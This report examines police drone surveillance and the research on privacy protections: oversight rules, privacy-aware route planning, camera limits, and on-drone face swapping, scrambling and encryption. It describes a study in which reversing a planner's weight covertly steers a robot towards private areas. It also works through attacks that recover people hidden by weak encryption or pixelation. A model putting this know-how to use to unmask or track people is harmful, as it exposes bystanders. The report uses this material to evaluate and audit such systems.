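Berkeley had reason to be cautious because in July 2025 other agencies used a statewide Flock tool to run searches marked "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration agencies, on its plate data, despite the city's policy of not helping with immigration enforcement. The board counted at least 42 places that had ended, paused or refused Flock contracts, many over data sharing, but its list includes Oakland, where the city council later approved a proposal that a committee had rejected. These cases involve plate readers, so they are only indirect evidence about drones, but they show that a department's sharing rules can fail when the vendor's settings allow wider access.

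### Who checks whether police follow the rules?

Police departments do most of the checking of their own drone programmes. In New York, pilots fill in a form for every flight, supervisors oversee the equipment, and the department investigates allegations of misuse itself. The policy provides for audits on request but sets no schedule. San Francisco's draft policy makes the head of the drone programme, who also runs the flights, responsible for ensuring that any audits take place.

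San Francisco's civilian Police Commission may also have limited power to add rules. In March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which gave police more freedom to use drones and other technology. The police's draft treats drones as exempt from the city's surveillance ordinance. *Letter Opposing DGO 10.12*, sent to the commission, concedes that Proposition E restricts new limits on police technology unless the city's elected supervisors agree. It argues that the commission can still enforce the proposition's condition that the technology must not infringe on privacy and civil liberties.

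Berkeley's draft called for an audit every two years, but the board wanted one every quarter. An operator who broke the rules would lose permission to fly until they had completed at least three hours of retraining, and would lose it permanently after three violations in five years. The board also wanted operators to log the reason for each flight and when recording started and stopped, so that an auditor could compare the log with the video.

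Even a department that follows every rule may not know whether its programme is worth the intrusion. A study funded by the US Justice Department found that Chula Vista had never formally evaluated its drones. The law centre recommended that Berkeley start with a 12-month trial, run with an outside research partner, that would end automatically unless the city council renewed it. Before the first flight, the city would have to set targets for response times, solved cases and privacy violations. Police would record the outcome of each call a drone attended, so researchers could compare it with the outcomes of similar calls where no drone flew.

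## Can a drone avoid filming people in the first place?

Most of the police rules described so far take effect after a drone has filmed somebody. A drone could also avoid flying over homes, keep its camera pointed away from them, carry a sensor that records less detail, or send a count of people instead of video. Future of Privacy Forum's *Drones and Privacy by Design* (2016) already had sections on building privacy into navigation controls and video analysis. Some police departments now have rules for the camera, but these depend on the pilot to follow them. The other protections have mostly been tried only in simulations, laboratories and short test flights.

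### Choosing a route that avoids homes

Route-planning software normally looks for the shortest safe path. A privacy-aware planner also counts exposure, for example by minimising

*J* = *L* + *w* × *H*

where *L* is the length of the route in metres, *H* is the number of those metres over homes, and *w* is the penalty for each of them. Suppose the direct route to a call is 1,000 metres long, with 200 metres over homes, and a detour of 1,300 metres passes over none. The direct route costs 1,000 + 200*w* and the detour costs 1,300, so the detour wins once *w* exceeds 1.5.

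The penalty determines how much extra flight time is acceptable for a given gain in privacy. At 15 metres per second, the detour adds 20 seconds, which matters little for a complaint about loud music but could matter a great deal in a shooting. A police department could therefore set a higher penalty for less urgent calls.

Banning flights over every sensitive area amounts to giving those areas an infinite penalty in route planning. Li (2024) points out in *Advanced Algorithms for Autonomous Guidance of Solar-powered UAVs* that if such areas cover much of the map, there may be no route that avoids them all. In a suburb with adjoining gardens, a drone could hardly leave its dock. The ban would also keep drones away from homes, where many emergency calls come from.

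Li bans only the core of each sensitive area and charges the drone for flying near it. The charge at any moment is

*F* = (*c*₂ − *E*) / (*c*₂ − *c*₁)

where *E* is the distance to the centre of the area, *c*₁ is the radius of the banned core, and *c*₂ is the distance beyond which exposure counts as zero. If *c*₁ is 20 metres and *c*₂ is 100 metres, a drone 60 metres away incurs a charge of 0.5 for every second it stays there. The planner adds up the charges from all the areas and chooses the route with the lowest total. In a two-dimensional simulation, that total was about 16% lower than for three planners that simply steered around the banned zones. The simulated drone had a complete map, and nothing on it moved.

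*Privacy-Aware UAV Flights through Self-Configuring Motion Planning* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2020) addresses homes that are missing from the map. The drone takes pictures as it flies, and a detector looks for private areas in them. Within a time limit, the planner then reroutes the part of the path that comes too close to these areas. If it can't find a route that avoids them, it also adjusts the camera, for instance by tilting it away.

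In simulations with many obstacles, this drone still intruded on private areas 29 to 47% of the time, depending on how far it could see and how much of the map it knew in advance. The range was 31 to 56% when it only rerouted and 40 to 63% when it only adjusted its camera. In a real flight, a DJI Matrice 100 drone used the system over a plot of 10 by 10 metres, where a blue box stood in for a private area. The system reduced the study's measure of privacy risk by 85% compared with the original path. But the drone had to photograph the box and send the pictures to a laptop to find out what to avoid.

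In follow-up flights with the same type of drone, a shorter time limit lowered the privacy score. According to *Online Adaptation for Autonomous Unmanned Systems Driven by Requirements Satisfaction Model*, a drone with a 96-second limit climbed, turned its camera and scored 96.6%. With a 60-second limit, it stayed on its path, turned only its camera and scored 83.1%. The second result is more relevant to police, who buy these drones for their speed.

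The scoring also involves a judgement about whose privacy matters most. Luo and colleagues gave sparse housing a weight of 8 and dense housing a weight of 2, so their planner tends to route the drone past a block of flats rather than an isolated house. That makes sense if a lone resident is easier to identify, but it exposes many more people.

### What routing can't prevent

A detour does little to stop a camera with a strong zoom from filming people. If the 1,300-metre detour consists of two equal straight legs, its furthest point is 415 metres from the direct route. From there, at a height of 120 metres, the 20-fold zoom from the earlier examples would still record homes in the middle of the direct route at about 100 pixels per metre, more than the 80 that the 2025 surveillance standard requires for making out people.

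A better planner would work out what the camera can see. *Method and apparatus for privacy-sensitive routing of an aerial drone* (Beaurepaire and Tuukkanen, 2019), a patent held by the company HERE, proposes using models of buildings to calculate whether the drone would have a line of sight to the buildings' sensitive features. Another patent, *Unmanned aerial vehicle privacy controls*, describes a drone that flies around one type of privacy zone and through another. The patents are not evidence that anyone has flown the designs they describe.

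The same software can be used to seek people out. In *Robots as AI Double Agents*, Shome, Kingston and Kavraki (2023) multiply each metre of a path by a weight if the camera sees a private area and divide it by the weight if not. Reversing the rule steers the drone towards private areas. With a weight of 2, the direct route in the example would then have a weighted length of 1,700 metres. A 1,300-metre route with 900 metres over homes would have a weighted length of 1,250, so the planner would select it over the direct route.

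In simulations, a robot arm and a wheeled robot each carried a camera near people. With the protective rule, the camera had a person's head in view for less than 0.25% of the path on average. With the rule reversed and a weight of 2, this rose to more than 58%, although the paths were less than 1.4 times as long as normal. An observer would not easily notice the difference. The simulations didn't include drones, but they show that a privacy-aware planner protects people only if someone checks its settings.

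Avoiding people also requires information about where they are. As Shome and colleagues put it, "a robot that avoids you is also tracking you". In *Human Aware UAS Path Planning in Urban Environments using Nonstationary MDPs*, Allamaraju, Kingravi and colleagues proposed a planner that adapts its routes as the number of people in each area changes. Street maps or census figures could supply some information about where people are without filming anyone, but live detection could not.

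### Where the camera points and when it records

Police drone pilots in Chula Vista may not point the camera down unless the drone is directly over the location of a call, according to UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program* (2026), a reprint of a San Diego Union-Tribune article. The article describes a drone climbing to between 200 and 300 feet (61 to 91 metres). If the wide camera from the earlier examples pointed at the horizon from an altitude of 61 metres, the ground would come into view about 90 metres ahead. A person there would be 42 pixels tall, twice as tall as the nearest person in view from an altitude of 120 metres.

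A minimum altitude would help, but American rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet (122 metres), and a zoom lens can cancel the effect of height. A cap on pixel density would account for both height and zoom. If a city allowed no more than 40 pixels per metre while a drone flew to a call, the camera in the example could zoom in about twofold at 120 metres and not at all at 55 metres. The drone already records its height, camera angle and zoom setting, so its software could enforce the cap.

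Current rules rely on drone operators to avoid filming people. *Drone First Responder Programs* (2023), by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a trained operator who controls both the flight and the camera. A programme guide from Skydio tells operators not to intentionally record places where people can reasonably expect privacy, and to take reasonable precautions against doing so by accident, such as turning the camera away. The leaflet Chula Vista Police Department's *Drone as First Responder (DFR) Program* also bans only intentional recording, with exceptions for warrants and emergencies. A pilot who accidentally films a garden may therefore not be breaking any rule.

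Drones would record fewer people if they recorded only at the scene. Route Fifty's *Policing police drones* (2023) reports advice not to record on the way, and to point the camera at the horizon or set it so wide that it can't identify anyone. Jay Stanley of the ACLU recommends something similar in a 2023 paper that Abrams (2025) attached to *Testimony in Opposition to Senate Bill 238* in Oregon. Stanley found that a number of departments do record on the way, with the camera pointing forward so that pilots can see the location as early as possible. That justifies live video, but pilots don't need to record it.

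Software could start recording automatically when the drone comes within, say, 100 metres of the address. Chula Vista's drones take about three and a half minutes to arrive, so this could remove up to seven minutes of video from each round trip. The California Court of Appeal's *Castañares v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2023) concerned more than 91 hours of video that the city's drones recorded in a single month, March 2021. The city said it would have had to check every recording by hand to protect faces, number plates and backyards, according to La Prensa San Diego, whose publisher had requested the video. The city had a reason to emphasise the work involved, because it was defending its refusal to release the footage, but its statement still suggests that the cameras had filmed private places.

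A rule that depends on the pilot also fails if the pilot ignores it. Stanley recalls that in 2004 the crew of a New York police aircraft, sent to watch a bicycle protest, filmed a couple on a dark rooftop balcony with a night-vision camera. The police video preserved evidence of the incident, which is a reason not to just switch off recording. A log of the camera's direction and zoom would let an auditor spot such behaviour without keeping pictures of everyone along the route. Chula Vista publishes each flight's path, destination and incident number, and could add the camera's direction and zoom. Arrieta and colleagues also want operators to disclose how strong the zoom is, who or what controls it, and any live AI analysis.

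Another proposal is technical. A drone inspecting a railway could electronically block out the part of the picture that shows neighbouring backyards. This suits a fixed inspection route, where the backyards are always in the same places, but it is much harder for a police drone following somebody through them.

### Sensors that record less detail

A sensor that can't capture fine detail limits what a drone can record without relying on the pilot's restraint. The simplest example is a low-resolution thermal camera. A sensor 160 pixels wide with a 57-degree field of view records about three pixels per metre from 50 metres away, close to the density of Baltimore's aerial pictures. It can't show a face or the colour of someone's clothes, but it can show where people go, which was often enough for Baltimore's analysts to identify them.

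Thermal cameras make people harder to identify but can make them easier to find, especially in the dark. In the Tanzanian woodland test, they revealed people whom a colour camera would have missed. Police drones routinely carry a thermal camera alongside a colour one, so it adds to what the police can see.

Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when the brightness it measures has changed by a set proportion since its last signal, so the camera doesn't take whole pictures. If the camera is fixed, an empty street produces almost no data and a walking person produces a moving outline. On a drone, the whole scene moves across the sensor, so buildings and parked cars produce data too.

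The image that an event camera doesn't record can also be partly recovered. Adding up the changes at each pixel gives an estimate of how its brightness changed over time, and researchers have trained neural networks to turn such data into recognisable greyscale video. The moving outlines may also preserve a person's gait, which was FarSight's best single cue for producing a shortlist. That result came from ordinary video, so it doesn't show how well gait recognition would work with an event camera on a drone, but it is a reason not to treat the data as anonymous.

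Blurring optics spread the light from each point before it reaches the sensor, so the drone never holds a sharp image that someone could steal or demand. The protection weakens as the drone gets closer. A blur of a quarter of a degree covers 52 centimetres at 120 metres, which hides a face completely. At 30 metres it covers 13 centimetres, about the width of a face, and a person's build and posture become much clearer. Software given the exact shape of the blur can also recover some of the lost detail.

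Researchers have mostly studied event cameras and blurring optics with laboratory equipment and footage from the ground. There is little evidence on how well either protects people filmed by a drone in service. Both would also remove detail that police want. A permanent blur would have hidden the difference between a lighter and a gun in the Chula Vista taco shop case.

Shome and colleagues review older methods for robots, such as reducing faces to extremely low resolution or degrading the video a remote operator sees. They note that these methods work on whatever the camera films and don't control where it is aimed.

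### Sending results instead of video

A drone with onboard detection doesn't have to send video. It can analyse each frame in working memory, transmit the result and overwrite the frame. The result might be a count ("14 people in the square"), a list of bounding boxes, or an alert that somebody has entered a yard. A box takes about 24 bytes, so sending 50 boxes 30 times a second uses 36 kilobytes a second, a small fraction of the data rate of a typical high-definition stream.

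Sending only boxes protects people from anyone who intercepts the radio link or breaks into the cloud storage. If San Francisco's drones had done this, the web address that exposed their live video would have shown rectangles instead of faces, but it would still have shown where people were. A list of boxes with map positions, updated every second, is very similar to the moving dots that Baltimore's analysts followed home.

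Counts of people reveal less about individuals, especially over large areas and long intervals. But a count of one in a garden can show that somebody is at home, and a drop to zero can show that they have gone out. A system designed to protect privacy would report only totals for areas with many people and would not send the track numbers that link the same person across frames.

A drone that sends only counts may still save video to a memory card, and on the Skydio X10 these cards are unencrypted. The operator may also change the settings to switch the video back on, and nobody on the ground could tell. Both would be harder if the drone had no card slot and accepted only software updates approved by an independent inspector.

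Operators will also want to see the picture that triggered an alert. If alerts were as unreliable as the boxes from the small detector tested on VisDrone, more than 40 of every 100 pictures an operator opened would not correctly show a person. Sending only the part of the frame inside the box would spare bystanders, but it would still show the detected person in full detail. A system could limit requests for pictures by logging each one and asking for a reason.

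Small computers can already handle the processing. The fruit-counting system described earlier ran entirely on one, though in a test and not as a privacy measure. This approach would suit counting animals, vehicles or people at a festival, because the operator needs only a number. The total would still leave out whatever the detector missed and include its false alarms. The approach is a poor fit for emergency calls, because officers want to see the scene before they arrive.

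## Can a drone hide people before anyone sees the footage?

A drone can hide the people in its video before transmitting it, so that an officer sees the scene but not who is in it. Software on the drone finds people in each frame and redacts them, which means it blurs, replaces or encrypts those parts of the image. Anyone the detector misses stays visible, and a person whose face is hidden may still be recognisable by other means. The designs differ most in who can recover the original picture.

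### Swapping each face for another

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-Protection Drone Patrol System based on Face Anonymization*, built a patrol drone that gives everyone it films a different face. A Jetson Xavier computer on the drone processes each frame in three steps:

1. A light detector called FaceBoxes finds each face. The software crops the picture and runs the detector again until the face fills enough of the crop, because the later networks work best on a tightly framed face.
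2. A second network reduces the face to a map of its parts, such as the nose, eyes and hair. The map keeps their shape and position but no colour or texture.
3. A third network paints a realistic face from the map, and the software pastes it over the original.

The new face has its features in the same places, so it can keep the person's expression. Training such a system is awkward, because image-generating networks learn by imitating real photographs, and the easiest way to succeed is to paint the original face again. Lee and colleagues therefore changed the penalty for differing from the original to

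penalty = max(0, *D* − *ε*)

where *D* is the distance between the two faces, as another network measures it, and *ε* is a margin. Once *D* falls below *ε*, the painting network gains nothing from a closer copy. The formula removes the pull towards the original but does not push the new face away from it. Lee and colleagues also had the training process judge the parts of the face separately and compare the result with a different person's photograph.

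To test the result, they trained a network to measure how different two faces are. Two pictures of the same person were 1.15 apart on average, and pictures of different people were 2.13 apart. The distance between an original and its replacement averaged 1.57, 1.94 and 2.59 on three sets of photographs. On two of the three sets, the replacement was on average closer to the original than a stranger's face. The averages don't show how many individual faces recognition software could still match.

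A drone that navigates by camera also relies on the video to find its way. Lee and colleagues ran ORB-SLAM2, a program that picks out corners and edges in video, builds a map from them and works out where the camera is. If swapping faces had disturbed those points, the drone might have misjudged its distance from a person's head. In side-by-side pictures, the points and distances were nearly the same with and without the swap, but the researchers gave no error figures for the comparison. In the flight test, the drone hovered in a laboratory while one person walked in front of it.

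The face-swapping networks work on images 256 pixels wide, but the wide camera in the earlier examples records a face about three pixels wide from 120 metres. Face swapping is therefore useful on a drone that flies low or zooms in. It does not change the person's clothes or walk.

The team published a journal version, *Development of a Privacy-Preserving UAV System With Deep Learning-Based Face Anonymization*, in 2021. Other researchers have since worked on hiding whole people, properties or frames.

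### Covering windows and private land

Fitwi, Chen and Zhu (2019), in *No Peeking through My Windows*, wanted to stop hobby drones from filming people inside their homes. They designed their software for a Raspberry Pi 3 B+, a cheap single-board computer on which neural-network detectors ran at fewer than two frames a second, so they relied on the simple shape of windows instead.

The software turns the frame grey and looks for the brightness threshold *t* that best separates window from wall. It does this by minimising

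*σ*²(*t*) = *w*₁(*t*) × *σ*₁²(*t*) + *w*₂(*t*) × *σ*₂²(*t*)

where *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² measure how much brightness varies within each of the two groups of pixels, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the groups' weights. It then keeps only the horizontal and vertical lines, traces the outlines they form and scrambles what lies inside. The scrambling pattern comes from the formula

*x*(*t*) = e^(*αt*) × [*x*₀ cos(*βt*) + ((*y*₀ − *αx*₀) / *β*) sin(*βt*)]

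with *α* = 0.005 and *β* = √(1 − *α*²). The starting values *x*₀ and *y*₀ act as the key, because anyone who has them can regenerate the pattern and uncover the window.

The formula for the scrambling pattern describes an ordinary wave that grows by about 3% with each swing. Fitwi and colleagues call the pattern chaotic, but the equation behind it is linear, and linear equations of this kind can't produce chaos. An attacker who works out two points on the wave can calculate all the others. How hard it is to find those two points depends on how the software turns the wave into pixels, which the paper doesn't specify. The scrambling would stop a casual viewer, but it is not strong encryption.

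Fitwi and colleagues' software found every window in a set of 17,400 pictures, two thirds of which contained windows, with a false-positive rate of 10.67%. It processed 8.69 frames a second on the Raspberry Pi. The pictures were probably easy, since the researchers say the method does not handle arched windows or more complex walls. It assumes a picture contains only windows and walls, but a street also has cars, trees and road markings. When the camera is more than 60 degrees from head-on, as when a drone looks steeply down into a garden, the software treats one window as several. The researchers tested the software on a board with a camera attached, without flying it.

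In *Privacy-Preserving Surveillance as an Edge Service Based on Lightweight Video Protection Schemes* (2021), the same three researchers and two new colleagues moved on to fixed cameras. The camera scrambles whole frames, and a server unscrambles them and masks windows and faces before anyone watches. A neural network now finds 98.8% of windows. The server also compares each face with a list of wanted people and leaves apparent matches unmasked. Fitwi, Chen and colleagues report that this check correctly clears 90.29% of people who aren't on the list. The rest, nearly one in ten, would stay visible and trigger an alert.

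*Near Real-time Privacy Protection* (Ahmed, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that blurs private property without having to detect windows or people. It matches live video from a small DJI drone to an aerial photograph of the area, looks up the official property boundaries and blurs everything inside them. At four checkpoints, the software placed points about 0.1 to 2.1 metres from their true positions, so a strip along a fence could stay visible. The method worked poorly at night and needed the camera to point straight down, as in the reference photograph. The blurring ran on a laptop on the ground, so the drone transmitted clear video of every garden before anything was hidden.

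A third line of work hides the picture from the computer that analyses it. Encrypting the radio link doesn't stop a server from seeing the video, since the server has to decrypt it to find people. *Privacy-Preserving Live Video Analytics for Drones via Edge Computing* (Nagasubramaniam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the detector between the drone and the server. The drone runs the first part of the network, which turns a frame into feature maps, grids of numbers that mark edges, shapes and more abstract patterns. It then adds random noise to the maps, replaces 30% of them with pure noise and sends the result. The server runs the rest of the network and returns boxes around any people it finds, which the drone can use to blur them.

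Somebody could train another network to rebuild the picture from the maps, so the researchers tried this. The rebuilt images closely resembled the originals without the noise, but adding it made the faces unrecognisable. The noise reduced average precision by 3% and recall by 7%, mostly because the detector missed small figures, and people usually look small from a drone. The researchers have not yet tried stronger reconstruction methods, and they emulated the drone in software.

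### Encrypting only people and vehicles

In October 2026, Yan and colleagues proposed encrypting parts of the picture according to what they show. The operator picks categories, such as people or people and cars. A small YOLO detector finds those objects, and the software alters only the pixels inside their boxes, so roads and buildings stay clear. The software can hide the objects in two ways.

The first is pixelation. The software divides each box into square blocks, whose side in pixels is

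*k* = max(6, ⌊min(*h*, *w*) / 8⌋)

where *h* and *w* are the height and width of the box and the half-brackets mean rounding down. A person in a box of 30 by 60 pixels gets blocks of 6 by 6, so 50 blocks make up the whole figure. The software replaces every block with its average colour and mixes the result with the original:

*P*enc = *α* × *P*pix + (1 − *α*) × *P*orig

Here *P*pix is the pixelated patch, *P*orig the original and *α* a number between 0 and 1. At *α* = 1, only the blocks remain. A network with about 50 million adjustable values, trained on pairs of pixelated and original images, restores the picture by filling in the detail in about 30 milliseconds.

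Yan and colleagues measured the restored images with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a score in decibels that rises as the error falls. The images scored 38.48 decibels when they hid people and 35.26 when they hid people and cars. A score of 38.48 means a typical error of about three brightness levels out of 255 across the whole image, most of which the software never changed. If the boxes filled 2% of the picture and everything else came back intact, the typical error inside them would be about 21 levels.

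Pixelation uses no secret key, so anyone who has the trained network can undo it. Someone without the network could train a similar one, because they can make as many training examples as they like by pixelating public photographs. When *α* = 1, the restoration is partly guesswork, because each block has reduced 36 pixels to one colour and the network fills in detail that is plausible but may be wrong. That would be a serious problem if police treated a restored face as evidence.

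When *α* is below 1, an attacker doesn't need a network at all. Mixing a block with its own average leaves the average unchanged, so the attacker can read the average, *A*, directly from the hidden image and solve the formula for the original:

*P*orig = (*P*enc − *α* × *A*) / (1 − *α*)

Suppose *α* is 0.9, the block's average is 120 and one pixel was originally 200. In the hidden image, that pixel becomes 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 200 = 128. The attacker calculates (128 − 0.9 × 120) / 0.1 and recovers 200. Rounding in the stored image causes errors of up to about five levels, and a wrong guess for *α* only changes the contrast. Training rewards values of *α* near 1, which make the rounding errors larger, but Yan and colleagues don't report the final value.

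### What happens if the noise never changes?

The second method hides people under random noise. It uses the XOR operation, written ⊕, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever the bits differ. Applying the same noise twice restores the original:

*d* ⊕ *k* ⊕ *k* = *d*

The software hides each pixel inside a box by calculating *Y* = *X* ⊕ *N*, where *X* is the original, *N* the noise and *Y* the hidden version. For example, a pixel of 200 combined with noise of 77 gives 133. Combining 133 with 77 gives 200 again, so repeating the calculation with the same noise restores the image exactly. The calculation takes half a millisecond.

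The noise comes from a key that the user chooses. A standard function, SHA-256, turns the key into a starting number, and a generator called PCG-64 expands that number into noise the size of the picture. Yan and colleagues don't mention a frame number or any other input that changes between frames, so the method as described gives every frame of the same size the same noise until somebody changes the key.

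Using the same noise in every frame is a serious flaw in video. Suppose a drone hovers over a square where one spot of pavement has a brightness of 120 and the noise at that position is 77. The boxes that hide people are rectangles, so their corners often contain pavement. When the spot falls in a corner, an attacker who has intercepted the video sees 120 ⊕ 77 = 53, where ⊕ means XOR. In other frames the spot lies outside every box, and the attacker sees 120. XORing 53 with 120 gives the noise, 77. Later a woman in a pale coat covers the spot and the video shows 133. The attacker XORs 133 with 77 and gets 200, the brightness of her coat.

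The attacker needs neither the key nor much computing power. Real pavement varies a little from frame to frame, but a small error in the guess usually produces a small error in the result, and averaging over many frames reduces it. On a busy day, the attacker could collect the noise wherever people walk. Even without knowing any pixel, the attacker can combine two hidden frames, which cancels the noise:

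*Y*₁ ⊕ *Y*₂ = (*X*₁ ⊕ *N*) ⊕ (*X*₂ ⊕ *N*) = *X*₁ ⊕ *X*₂

Combining two recordings encrypted with the same noise can cancel the noise and leave a jumble of the two original pictures, in which outlines may be visible. If a court released one decrypted recording, anyone with the encrypted copy could also work out the noise at every uncovered position and remove it from other recordings made with the same key.

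The generator is a separate weakness. PCG-64 belongs to a family that programmers use for simulations and statistics, where numbers only need to look random. In *Practical seed-recovery for the PCG Pseudo-Random Number Generator*, Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage (2020) describe a method for working out the generator's hidden state from its output. They estimate that this takes about 20,000 hours of processor time for PCG-64, as Cook (2026) reports in *Hacking the lehmer64 RNG*, or 20 hours on a thousand processor cores.

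This method requires a stretch of known noise, which the attacker can get from the pavement. It reveals the noise for the entire picture, including places where nobody has walked yet. If the noise never changes, the attacker has to do this only once per key. A short or common password would be even easier to attack, because a computer can test guesses against the known noise very quickly.

Both weaknesses are easy to fix. A standard cipher such as AES, in a mode that mixes in a never-repeating frame number, would give each frame new noise that nobody knows how to predict. Video compression is harder to handle. Drones normally compress video by discarding fine detail, and if that happens after the XOR step, the noise no longer cancels properly. The software would have to encrypt the compressed data instead or send the hidden regions without loss, which takes more bandwidth.

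Yan and colleagues tested both methods on images from the VisDrone dataset rather than in flight, using a detector that scored 27.6% mAP50. They acknowledge that people the detector misses remain exposed. The operator also chooses which categories to hide, and could choose to hide none.

### Recognising a face without seeing it

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer. In a toy version, someone hides the number 5 by adding a secret 100, and 7 by adding a secret 200. A server adds 105 and 207 to get 312 without access to the original numbers. Whoever holds the secrets subtracts 300 to get the answer, 12. Real schemes also support multiplication, and they let anyone encrypt data with a public key while only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it.

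*Secure and Efficient UAV-Based Face Detection via Homomorphic Encryption and Edge Computing* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone system that identifies people from encrypted images of their faces. A customer, such as a police force, sends its public key to the company flying the drone. A light detector on the drone finds and crops each face, and the drone encrypts the crop. A nearby server runs a recognition network on the encrypted face and sends back an encrypted result, which the customer decrypts to learn who the person is.

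A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which the encryption allows. But between layers it usually applies a function such as "replace negative numbers with zero", which the encryption doesn't directly support. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues replace these functions with polynomials that behave similarly, or square the numbers instead.

The network's task was to identify which of 11 volunteers a face belonged to, although the paper's title refers to face detection. The pictures came from cameras 1.5 to 5 metres up and 2 to 17 metres away, and the researchers shrank each face to 28 by 28 pixels. The network was right 95.1% of the time on encrypted faces and 95.6% on unencrypted ones, so encryption reduced accuracy only slightly. However, the task was far easier than finding one person among thousands. The network also cannot label a face as unknown, so it would identify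 any stranger as one of the 11.

The researchers tested everything in simulation and did not measure speed or energy use, so how long the method would take is unknown. A rough calculation suggests it would be slow. The method first copies the overlapping parts of each face, which turns 784 pixels into 3,136 numbers. At the smallest setting, the encrypted version consists of two lists of 8,192 large numbers. If each of these takes 100 bits, one face grows from 784 bytes to about 205 kilobytes. Sending 50 faces a second would take about ten megabytes a second, several times the data rate of a typical high-definition stream. The server then has to rearrange the encrypted data dozens of times for each filter in the first layer of the network. The highest security setting uses lists four times as long, and the accuracy of one version fell to 93.1% at that setting.

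The encryption hides the face from the server and from anyone who breaks into it. The drone still processes the unencrypted face, because it has to find the face before encrypting it. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues accept that the company flying the drone can see the faces, but say it doesn't know whose they are. The design doesn't stop the company from running its own face recognition. The police still get the person's name, as they would without encryption, so the system makes face recognition more confidential but doesn't prevent it.

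### What does a guarantee of 0.8 promise?

A blurring system normally comes with an average success rate from a test. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception*, tried to calculate a minimum probability that a particular stream of video has exposed nothing. The user writes a rule, for example that no face may appear whenever a person does, and sets a threshold such as 0.8. The software then handles each frame as follows:

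1. A detector looks for the objects in the rule and gives each a confidence score.
2. The software converts the scores into a minimum probability that the detector is right. It uses a table of how often the detector was wrong on labelled example pictures, a technique called conformal prediction.
3. It multiplies this probability by the total from all earlier frames.
4. If the new total is below the threshold, it blurs or blacks out more objects and calculates again. Otherwise it releases the frame.

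The total after frame *k* is

*G*ₖ = *G*ₖ₋₁ × *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the minimum probability that frame *k* obeys the rule. In an example that Choi and colleagues give, the earlier frames have a total of 0.8 and the new one has 0.7, so the stream drops to 0.56.

A guarantee of 0.8 means at least an 80% chance that every frame so far obeys the rule, so up to one stream in five may contain an exposed face. It doesn't mean that the software hides 80% of faces. A single clear frame may be enough to harm someone walking past.

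The total can never rise, because the software multiplies it by a number no greater than 1 for each frame. If every frame had a minimum probability of 99.9%, the total would drop below 0.8 after 224 frames, or 16 seconds at 14 frames a second, and no amount of blurring could bring it back above the threshold. To stay at 0.8 for a 40-minute flight at that speed, the 33,600 frames would need to average more than 99.999%. Choi and colleagues report totals of 0.81 for a robot moving around a home and 0.84 for a ground robot on the road, but keeping the total that high on a long patrol would be much harder.

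The guarantee also depends on the labelled examples being from the same kind of scene as the flight. If the operator prepared the software with pictures taken on clear days, the 0.8 figure is unreliable at dusk or in fog.

In the tests, the software hid or detected 97% of the people in sequences of 10 to 200 pictures. Choi and colleagues assembled these sequences from unrelated photographs in a standard collection, not from continuous aerial video, so people were probably much larger than in drone footage. For each type of object in the rule, the software took 159 milliseconds to process a frame of 1,600 by 900 pixels on a server processor and 69 on a workstation graphics card. Hiding people, cars, buses and bicycles would therefore cut the speed on the graphics card from 14 frames a second for one type to about four.

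Choi and colleagues say the rule for the drone demonstration hides all people, cars, buses and bicycles, but the formula only requires that no person be visible at the same time as a bicycle, car or bus. Someone alone in an empty park could stay in full view, and on a busy street the software could satisfy the formula by hiding the vehicles and leaving the people visible. The calculated probability that the formula is satisfied would be correct in both cases, so a city relying on such a system would need someone to check the rule as well as the probability.

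### Who can still see the people?

In every design, the camera first records people clearly, so the operator's control over the drone matters as much as the method used to hide them. The table gives each design as its developers described it.

| Design | What it hides | From whom | Reversible? | Who holds the key | Ran on a flying drone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swapping (2020) | Faces | Everyone who receives the video | No, unless the drone keeps the original | No key | Yes, hovering in a laboratory |
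| Window scrambling (2019) | Windows | Viewers without the starting values | Yes | Whoever sets the starting values | No |
| Map-based blurring (2025) | Private land | Viewers of the processed video | Clear video reaches the laptop anyway | No key | A drone flew, but the laptop did the blurring |
| Split detector (2024) | The whole frame | The server | The researchers' own attack failed to recover faces | No key | No, emulated in software |
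| Selective pixelation (2026) | Chosen categories, such as people | Casual viewers | Yes, approximately, and more exactly if *α* is below 1 | No key, but the trained network acts as one | No |
| Selective XOR encryption (2026) | Chosen categories, such as people | Viewers without the key, until they work out the noise | Yes, exactly | Whoever chose the key | No |
| Homomorphic encryption (2025) | Faces and names | The server; the drone company sees faces but gets no names | Yes | The customer, such as the police | No, simulated |
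| Blurring with a guarantee (2025) | Objects named in the rule | Everyone who receives the processed video | Not where it blacks them out | No key | Demonstrated on drone video; the paper doesn't say where the software ran |

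## How well does hiding people hold up in tests?

Most designs in the previous section hide only what a detector finds. A viewer may still identify someone in the video if the detector missed them in a few frames, if software can undo the blurring, or if their clothes and walk remain visible. Researchers have measured all three risks, mostly with street-level cameras and rarely with drones.

### How likely is one clear frame?

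Detector scores usually count still images, but in a video one clear frame may be enough to expose somebody. Suppose a detector finds a person with recall *r* in each frame, and that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely. The chance that it finds the person in all *n* frames is *r*ⁿ, so the chance of at least one clear frame is

*P* = 1 − *r*ⁿ

At 30 frames a second, ten seconds of video contains 300 frames. With a recall of 99%, *P* is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Keeping *P* to 5% would require a recall of about 99.98%. Drone detectors fall far short of that. DroneScan-YOLO, described earlier, missed 37% of pedestrians in still images. At that rate, if misses were independent, only about one pedestrian in 100 would stay hidden for ten frames, or a third of a second.

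Real misses are not independent, because someone half hidden in one frame is usually still half hidden in the next. If 1,000 people are each in view for 300 frames (ten seconds), a detector with 99% recall and independent misses would leave about 950 of them clearly visible at least once, for three frames on average. A detector that found 990 people in every frame and never found the other ten would also have 99% recall, but it would expose only those ten, for the full ten seconds. Correlated misses therefore expose fewer people for longer, and those people are likely to be the ones who are hard to detect, such as people who are small in the picture or partly hidden.

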